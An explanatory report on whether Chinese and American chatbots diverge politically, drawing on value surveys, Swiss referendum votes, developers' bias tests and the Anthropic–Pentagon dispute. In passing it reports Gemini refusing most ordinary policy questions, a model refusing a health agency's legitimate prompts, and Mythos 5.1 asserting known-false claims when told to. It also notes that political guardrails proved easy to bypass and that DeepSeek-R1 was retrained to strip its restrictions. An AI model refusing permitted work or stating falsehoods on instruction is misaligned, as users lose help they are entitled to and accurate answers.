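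A slant in shared data reaches every developer who uses that data, including those with no connection to the government that produced it. To remove it, a developer has to find phrases scattered over millions of ordinary web pages and repeat pre-training, or correct the model's answers afterwards in each language. But a shared slant doesn't divide chatbots into opposing groups. If American and Chinese models all become more favourable to Beijing in Chinese, their average position in that language shifts, but the differences between them need not grow. The English datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined would have a similar effect on left-right politics, since the positions in the pre-training collections correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 even though different developers had assembled them.

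Training data could cause a lasting split only if developers stopped using the same data. If Chinese companies trained mainly on a state-approved corpus and their rivals did not, the difference would begin in pre-training, and the kind of retraining that unblocked R1 might no longer remove it.

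## Surveys of political and moral positions across many models

Chinese and American chatbots differ most clearly on questions about China. A broader split would require them to differ on ordinary subjects too, such as taxes, divorce or the minimum wage. Surveys that put the same questions to many models seem to conflict on whether such a split exists. Two found that a model's country of origin makes little or no difference, while another found that models' portrayals of political figures vary with the region of their makers.

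### A Swiss voting questionnaire

Smartvote is a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with election candidates. One question asks whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler put Smartvote's 75 questions to 72 models, in German and with arguments for and against each proposal, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The main analysis covers 66 models and 67 questions.

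A model had to answer "yes" (100 points), "rather yes" (75), "rather no" (25) or "no" (0), without any explanation. The agreement between two respondents, whose answers to a question are a and b, is:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (a − b)² / 100²)

If one respondent answers "yes" and the other "rather yes", they differ by 25 points and score 93.75 for that question. "Rather yes" against "rather no" scores 75, and "yes" against "no" scores 0. Because the formula squares the differences, one "yes" against "no" lowers the score as much as 16 differences of 25 points. Squaring helps parties whose members give moderate answers, but Barmettler found almost the same ordering of parties with unsquared differences.

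All 66 models fell within a narrow range to the left of the average member of parliament. Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, though for many models it was highest with the Green Liberals, who are closer to the centre. A model's country made no detectable difference (p = 0.872). Shuffling the country labels at random would produce differences at least as large as those observed 87% of the time.

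Barmettler also compared the leading models of 19 families with one another. Their average agreement was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% for politicians of the same party. In points, the typical difference was about 28 between two models and 34 between two politicians of the same party. The gap is modest, but striking given that the models come from rival companies in several countries.

The figures leave out the four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions. Two were Google's, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 84%. Since refusing is also a norm, chatbots as a whole are less alike than the 66 included in the figures.

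The Chinese government and Musk have little reason to influence how a chatbot answers questions about Swiss wages, so the questionnaire is a good test of whether political pressure on other subjects has affected a model's general outlook. The Chinese models' answers showed no sign that it had.

### What happens when models vote on real proposals

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums from 2021 to 2026 and asked each for a yes or a no. Gemini refused almost every time, leaving eight models. Agreement with a party now meant the share of referendums on which the model's answer matched the party's recommendation.

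The models moved towards the centre. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points and with the Greens by 33, but with the pro-business FDP by only 6. Five of the eight models now agreed most with a party called The Centre. The change of scale explains part of the fall, because a mild disagreement that used to score 75 now scores 0. That lowers agreement in general but doesn't explain why the left-wing parties lost so much more than the others.

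This result limits what one can conclude from abstract questionnaires, which are the basis for most claims that chatbots lean left. A model may answer in favor of a minimum wage in general and still answer against a particular bill. Barmettler suggests that models answer more cautiously once a proposal has concrete drawbacks, and that they then agree less with left-wing parties because those parties more often recommend change.

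Caution clearly explains two of the models:

| Model | Developer's country | Yes votes, in German | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 48% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 50% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | China | 45% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | United States | 6% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 54% | 81% |
| Command A | Canada | 50% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 65% | 58% |
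| Mistral Large | France | 17% | 50% |

Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals. It rejected 91% of those that progressives supported and 94% of those that conservatives supported, so its votes didn't show the rightward lean that other tests found. Because Grok rejected nearly everything, it agreed with each party about as often as that party recommended a no.

The other six models voted yes about half the time, so general caution is a weaker explanation for their move to the centre. They may have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of 48 votes, and any voter who does that will agree most with the party that wins most often. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy for votes held after a model's release, but there were few of these (eight each for Command A and Llama). The government also wrote the summaries, and DeepSeek followed the government's recommendation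 89% of the time. The experiment shows that a questionnaire is a poor guide to how a model will vote, but it is weaker evidence that the models are centrists.

The models' answers differed more on the referendums than on the questionnaire, but the differences did not follow country of origin. One of the two outliers is American and the other is French, while the Chinese models' answers were yes about as often as those of GPT and Claude.

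### Whose moral values?

Political parties differ between countries, so comparing Chinese and American values requires another measure. For *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models two surveys that thousands of people in both countries had already answered. The first was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about matters such as care, loyalty and authority. The second was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism can be justified. Each model answered both surveys 20 times under each set of conditions.

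The researchers first adjusted for some respondents giving higher ratings to everything. They then compared rating patterns using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two respondents have the same priorities, 0 when their priorities are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Someone who rates three actions 2, 3 and 4 has a similarity of 1 with someone who rates them 6, 7 and 8.

All 20 models resembled American respondents more than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than similarity to Americans. This gap was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the moral questionnaire, the model's origin had no detectable effect on the gap.

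Much of the tilt on the World Values Survey came from a few subjects. Models and Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. Chinese models even rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. On the moral questionnaire, models and Americans gave much higher ratings to statements about care. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training a chatbot to be harmless could produce this, and that the large share of English text online and the copying of American models may also contribute.

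Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made its answers only a little more like those of Chinese respondents. On the World Values Survey, matching the language to the respondents and matching the assigned nationality each raised similarity by about 0.04.

The study's comparison leaves out the subjects that Chinese law restricts most, because Chinese respondents had not answered the World Values Survey's questions about political regimes. Five models refused some of the ethical questions every time, and the main analysis of that survey excludes them. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese respondents, so a tilt towards Americans isn't always a sign of foreign values. But all 20 models tilted more strongly towards Americans than the Chinese average did.

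### How models portray political figures

For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues inferred models' views from how they described people, rather than asking for their opinions. In late 2024, they asked 19 models to "tell me about" 3,991 people, mostly politicians, soldiers and activists. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation, said "someone" had written it, and asked how the writer seemed to feel about the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. They tested each model in up to six languages, depending on which it supported.

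The researchers gave each person one or more of 61 tags, such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings by tag. The largest dimension of variation (54.7%) ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Another dimension (11.3% of the variation) ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world.

Western models portrayed people associated with human rights, equality and minorities relatively favourably. Chinese models were harsher on China's critics. When American models answered in English and Chinese models in Chinese, the American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

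That last comparison changes both the language and the maker, and the regional averages have the same problem to a lesser degree. Three of the four Chinese models supported only Chinese and English, so a third of the Chinese group's model-language combinations were in Chinese, compared with just over a tenth of the Western group's. Waight and colleagues found that American models also describe Beijing more favourably in Chinese, so some of the apparent effect of the maker's region is probably due to language.

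Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Gemini was the most progressive and Grok the least, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini. The study tested Grok 1.5, which predates xAI's 2025 changes. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures who support the West than Baidu's model. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

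### General values and named people

These findings are compatible, because two models can share general values and still describe a particular dissident differently. Suppose 100 people have the human rights tag and ten of them are Chinese dissidents. Two models rate the other 90 identically, but one rates each dissident 0.5 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average for the tag is then 0.05 lower, which appears to show a less favorable view of human rights in general, although the ratings differ for only ten people. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that a person's region of origin could distort the comparison by tag. Recalculating the averages without Chinese people would show how much of the difference is general.

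Smartvote and the two values surveys do not cover people such as dissidents. Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to control what a chatbot writes about a dissident, but hardly any reason to change its answer on divorce. Post-training, which Bladon and Bent consider the source of national slant, also lets a developer change a chatbot's answers on particular subjects without changing the rest.

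Even on disputes between states, however, a model doesn't always side with its maker's country. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, described 109 historical events and asked four models to choose between two national views of each. Fourteen events involved the United States and China, and each model judged them three times:

| Model | Developer's country | American view | Chinese view | Both equally correct | Both wrong |
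|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | China | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

The two American models differed far more from each other than Llama did from the Chinese model. On US-Soviet disputes, 64% of the Russian model's answers favored the American view.

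*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) had four models vote as United Nations delegates on 5,602 resolutions from 1946 to 2012. Qwen and DeepSeek tended to disagree with China's actual votes, and Gemini agreed with the United States less than with 180 other delegations.

The same study offers some evidence that Chinese models form a group on subjects unrelated to China. When the models had to label American news articles as left, centre or right, Qwen and DeepSeek made statistically indistinguishable mistakes on race, immigration and abortion. Gemini differed clearly from the other three models on all three topics. GPT also differed from both Chinese models, except that its mistakes on abortion were statistically indistinguishable from DeepSeek's. The evidence for a Chinese group is weak because it comes from only two similar models,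 and because mislabelling an article about abortion isn't the same as taking a position on it.

### The dispute over political questionnaires

Researchers disagree about whether questionnaires measure anything stable. Few people ask a chatbot to rate divorce from 1 to 10, and a model that must answer with a number can't explain a mixed view. Buyl and colleagues had this problem when they designed their prompts. They reported that asking a model to evaluate someone "from a moral perspective" often led to refusals, whereas simply asking for a description worked well.

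Salnikov and colleagues tested how small changes to a forced choice affected models' answers. When they named the country behind each view, the Russian model chose the American view of disputes with China 14% of the time, down from 71%, and mostly answered that both views were equally correct. When they attached the wrong country's name to each view, Qwen and Llama rejected both views in most cases. The answers therefore depended on more than the content of the arguments, though the mismatched names may simply have confused the models.

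Rewording a question can also move a model's score on the Political Compass, a popular online test. Röttger and colleagues (2024) asked whether the compass was a "spinning arrow". In reply, Barmettler cites *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 26 models and three political tests. According to Barmettler, the study found that differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing less than 2%. If so, questionnaires are fairly reliable for comparing models, but less reliable for measuring how far models are from the political centre, because that also depends on which questions the test includes.

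Comparisons between models can change with the method. Gemini was the most progressive American model in Buyl and colleagues' study. But when Zhang and colleagues had four models write neutral summaries of political news, Gemini's were slightly closer to right-leaning outlets' coverage than the other models' were. The similarity scores differed by at most 0.005, and the studies used different versions of Gemini, so neither result is much evidence of Google's intentions.

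The models' answers can also depend on the language of the questions, which is a problem especially for Smartvote, because they answered it only in German. On the referendums, Llama's share of yes votes rose from 65% in German to 94% in Italian. Mistral's rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. GPT-5.4's share hardly changed.

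Other studies disagree about how common this is. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2026) found very few significant differences across five languages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which used 11 paraphrases of each statement, found significant variation across 14. Haslett and colleagues' results suggest that asking moral questions in Chinese would not by itself separate Chinese from American models. Barmettler's data can't be used to determine whether the same is true of questions about Swiss policy.

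### Is the shared centre moving?

To detect a shift in the centre, researchers have to ask the same questions repeatedly. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models and found that six had moved left and six right. With so few pairs, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least ten had moved the same way. If three quarters of all updates moved models to the left, this test would detect it only 39% of the time. The data rule out a near-universal shift but are compatible with a moderate one.

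*POW* (2025) tested each model's default position and its "Overton window", the range of positions it would argue for. It found that early models were near the centre, while later ones from most providers were much more left-leaning and liberal. Alibaba's Qwen 3, however, appeared less liberal than its predecessors. OpenAI's newer models would argue for a wider range of views, though still mostly liberal ones.

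*Changing Tunes*, a more recent study presented at a 2026 workshop, put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks. The answers were generally neutral but, in contrast to earlier findings, moved increasingly to the right. The changes were small, varied by topic and model, and often coincided with the release of a new version. The models also hedged more over time.

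This is the best evidence of a moving centre, because the questions stayed the same and the measurements were frequent. It doesn't necessarily contradict *POW*, since models could have moved left over several generations and then partly back. A rightward shift would fit pressure from the United States government, but it could also come from new training methods or from an effort to sound less opinionated. The study covered neither Grok nor any Chinese model, so it can't show whether the spread between all the main chatbots changed at the same time.

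Scores for even-handedness allow a rough check on the spread between American developers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how consistent models are in tone and helpfulness when they receive politically opposed requests. Its average of the two scores for four developers' models was:

| Developer | Model from 2025 | Score | Model from 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
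| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 64.7% | GPT-5.5 | 57.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.4% | Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 50.5% | Grok 4.3 | 48.4% |

The mean score barely changed, from 55.6% to 53.5%, while the standard deviation fell from 8.4 to 3.6 points. On this measure the four developers became more alike, even though xAI was trying to stand out. But scores vary widely between releases. GPT-5.2 scored 43.0% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 67.5%, so a different choice of models could reverse the result. Two models can also be equally even-handed and still give opposite answers when asked for their own views.

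Short-lived changes make occasional surveys harder to interpret. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes a system that asks chatbots about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused questions about abortion more often, then returned to normal a week later, so a survey from that week alone would have made it look more cautious than usual.

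Repeated surveys also need to cover more than one language. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Same Model, Different Politics?* that studies of drift typically assume the language of the questions makes no difference. If an update changes a model's English answers more than its Spanish ones, a series of English-only surveys will overstate how far the model has moved in Spanish.

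## How other developers and users responded

Since early 2025, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published their own measurements of political bias. Surveys of chatbots' answers can detect a change but not the reason for it, and the companies that train the models know more about the reasons. All three have an interest in looking neutral, but their documents record what each company was trying to change.

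### Meta measures itself against Grok

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The announcement, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), concedes that all leading language models have historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and attributes this to the training text available on the internet. Meta reported three improvements over Llama 3.3:

- Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated topics, down from 7%
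- unequal refusals, where the model turns down one side more than the other, fell below 1%
- answers with a strong political lean were half as common, at a rate "comparable to Grok"

Meta could have compared itself with any rival, and it chose Grok, whose owner markets it as less left-leaning. Hotelling's model predicts that a rival moves towards a newcomer, while Mullainathan and Shleifer's predicts that it moves away. Meta's stated aim fits Hotelling's model better. This is weak evidence, though, because Grok did not clearly lean right in early 2025, so matching it need not have meant moving right. The announcement also omits the questions and the grading method, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

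Experts quoted in Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) thought Meta was catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI more than pursuing neutrality. They may be right, but Meta was not complying with the United States order, which Trump signed three and a half months later.

### What OpenAI scores

OpenAI built a larger test, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic appears in five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. On immigration, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

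A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- echoing and amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for just one
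- declining a political question without a valid reason

None of these faults is specific to the left or the right. A model that volunteered socialist opinions half the time and conservative ones the other half would score badly, even though its average position was in the middle. A better score on this test therefore isn't evidence that ChatGPT moved to the right.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Among the older models, o3 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.138 and 0.107. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate good behaviour scored above zero, so zero is not a realistic target. Charged liberal questions drew more biased answers than charged conservative ones, which may reflect the left lean that outside researchers have measured.

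The company also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code, so the rate among political answers could be higher. If, hypothetically, only 1% of answers concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased.

The grades are based on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. In one of the principles, "Seeking the Truth Together", OpenAI commits ChatGPT to being objective by default, with the user in control. Elsewhere OpenAI describes settings that let people adjust the chatbot's tone and style without changing the facts, and says it has held feedback sessions with groups from across the political spectrum.

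OpenAI tested only its own models, so the results can't be used to rank Grok or other companies' models. It also left out answers that rely on web search, which is a large omission because much of Grok's preference for Republicans before the 2026 elections seemed to come from its searches.

### How Anthropic ranks its rivals

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, does include rival companies' models. The test uses 1,350 pairs of matched requests from opposite political sides, on 150 topics mostly from American politics. The requests range from persuasive essays to funny stories.

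Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. The main score, even-handedness, measured whether the model being tested helped both sides with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. Anthropic also measured how often the model refused and how often its responses acknowledged opposing views.

Four of the six models it tested also appear in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, the comparison of tone and helpfulness described in the previous section:

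| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness score | Consistency study's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 62.7% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 64.7% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the four in Anthropic's test but first in the other study, where Claude Opus 4.1 drops to last. Both tests give models politically opposed requests, so even similar methods can produce very different rankings.

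A developer that grades its own model chooses the standard, and this probably matters more than any favouritism in the grading. In Anthropic's evaluation, Claude was the grader and scored Google's and xAI's models slightly ahead of Anthropic's on the main measure. GPT-5 graded the same responses and agreed with Claude's judgement of even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But Anthropic also chose to measure how often models acknowledge opposing views, and on that measure its own models came first and second, with 46% and 35%, followed by Grok with 34%.

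The setup may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, and the public ChatGPT might have done better. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, and Anthropic itself says system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

Llama 4 Maverick scored only 66%, compared with 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused 9% of requests, the highest rate in the test, although Meta had reported a rate below 2% on its own questions. Llama's score also varied the most with the choice of grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts in which GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of responses even though one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The test's designer has to decide whether an evasive answer counts as fair treatment.

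Grok's 96% also shows that even-handedness reveals little about which side a model prefers when forced to choose. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still pick the same party whenever a tester insists on an answer, as Grok 4.7 usually did before the November 2026 elections.

Anthropic has kept measuring political bias in its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has one section on political bias and even-handedness and another on election integrity.

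### Did the order cause any of this?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic starts training Claude on character traits that include political balance |
| February 2025 | Anthropic starts reporting a political bias assessment for each new model |
| April 2025 | Meta announces less political lean in Llama 4 |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs the order |
| 9 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its test |
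| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its automated test |
| 11 December 2025 | The White House budget office issues its guidance |

Anthropic's training for political even-handedness began well over a year before the order. The traits it rewarded included answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and discussing subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. The order can't explain why Anthropic started this work, but it could have influenced what the company did later. By November 2025, for example, Anthropic had also added instructions on even-handedness to its public chatbot's system prompt.

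Whether the order influenced OpenAI is harder to judge. OpenAI called its test the result of a "months-long effort" and published it eleven weeks after the order, so the work could have begun before or after it. Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's mentions the order. OpenAI's stated reason is that people will use ChatGPT to learn only if they trust it to be objective, and Anthropic's is that it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's intensifying campaign against "woke AI". The timing makes it plausible that the order had some influence, perhaps more on the companies' decisions to publish than on how they trained their models.

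Developers may also have had some influence on the government. The budget office's guidance suggests testing with prompt pairs, a method Anthropic had used since February 2025. But the method is fairly obvious, so the government may not have borrowed it from anyone.

These efforts may not have changed the chatbots' political positions. Brookings, an American think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, five of them mainstream and two openly political. Only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. However, a quiz that sorts people by party could easily miss a shift as small as the rightward drift that *Changing Tunes* found. Developers seem to have worked mostly on tone, refusals and unrequested opinions, and a model can improve on all three without changing its positions on issues such as the minimum wage.

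### Versions for governments and vetted customers

Developers do build separate versions for governments. The best public description of one comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. It differs from the commercial Claude in at least two ways:

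- *Safeguards*: the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and has no means of intervening.
- *Usage policy*: the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed activities such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

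The policy was purely a contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

These differences concern what officials may do with the model, and the court's description includes nothing about left-right politics. An episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, suggests why an agency might want its own version. In 2025 it used the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts because safeguards written for the public also restricted experts. Anthropic then worked with its partners to let the agency use the model for its work.

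A separate version doesn't always require separate training. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable blocks certain biology and cybersecurity tasks that Mythos allows for vetted users. The cost of a separate version, V in the earlier decision rule, is low when only the safeguards have to differ.

Customers can also make their own versions. Anthropic exempts businesses that build on Claude from its standards of political balance as long as they follow its usage policy, so a campaign group could give Claude a partisan system prompt. Mythos 5.1 may be easier to misuse this way, since Anthropic reports that it was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert low-harm claims it knew to be false when instructed to in a system prompt.

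The companies describe changing their general products to make them more politically neutral. Meta announced its changes for all users of Llama 4, OpenAI compared successive versions of its general models, and Anthropic did not limit Claude's character training to one country or customer. The decision rule predicts this response to a mild demand that few customers would object to. Some products have varied by location for more conspicuous content, such as Grok's sexualised images.

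### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about permitted uses of Claude, not whether its answers leaned left. But it shows what the government may do to a vendor that rejects its terms.

Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude in autumn 2025. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

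Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law has not caught up with it. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

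Defense Secretary Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said other vendors had not raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but the two disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse to sell its product for a particular use. Pentagon officials also objected to a proposal that, by their account, would have required them to call Anthropic in real time for an exception.

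Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to lift the restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without them. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second implied that Claude was essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the company "radical left, woke". Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The word "woke" recalls the 2025 order, but the disagreement in the negotiations was about usage restrictions. A Pentagon memorandum of 2 March did warn that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", but the court found very little in the record to explain the memorandum's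 concerns.

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the results conflict.

On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had acted without giving it a proper chance to respond. The judge noted that Anthropic can't access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government's conduct also undermined its case. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on a possible contract. In April, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

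The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other designation, refusing in April to suspend it while the case continued. The court weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, a ruling that Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. The dissenting judge disagreed with the majority about how the law defines a supply chain risk.

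On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by late November, so the September ruling still stood.

Anthropic had wide support. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, even though OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the ban. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who considered the "woke AI" order probably constitutional, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. His two positions are consistent, because a government's right to choose what it buys does not necessarily allow it to punish a company for refusing to sell.

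The case also shows that the decision rule leaves out a possible loss, because it assumed that a developer loses nothing by declining a contract. Anthropic had an agreement worth up to $200 million and told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In the last row of the rule's table, the developer declined because a separate version earned −1 and declining earned 0. If the government added a penalty of 3 for declining, that option would earn −3 and the separate version would become the better choice. Other vendors may now make a similar calculation about political neutrality, although the Anthropic case does not show that any has.

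### What users choose

Users' preferences could also make chatbots more neutral or split them along political lines. In the study of perceived slant that Harrison describes, many models could give more neutral answers when prompted to, and more users trusted those answers. A developer that made its default answers more neutral might therefore gain users from both parties.

However, people's trust in one answer is a weak guide to which chatbot they will use. OpenAI says politically slanted questions are rare in its real traffic. A better test would give people two chatbots that differ only in slant, let them use both for their own tasks, and record which one they still use a month later.

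Some companies openly sell chatbots with a political slant. Brookings describes newer models on conservative social media sites that are dividing chatbots along political lines, but it found their performance uneven. Users who want a partisan answer may not need a partisan chatbot, because Brookings found the guardrails against politicisation easy to get around in every chatbot it tested except Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

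The popularity of Chinese chatbots in China is even weaker evidence of users' political preferences, because people in mainland China mostly choose among services that have all passed the same political tests. Chinese authorities block ChatGPT, and Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Outside China, users of Chinese open-weight models have more choice. Perplexity and Microsoft, for example, retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its political restrictions, evidently because they wanted it for its other abilities. A smaller business that uses a Chinese model to sort invoices has no reason to pay for such retraining and may never notice the restrictions.
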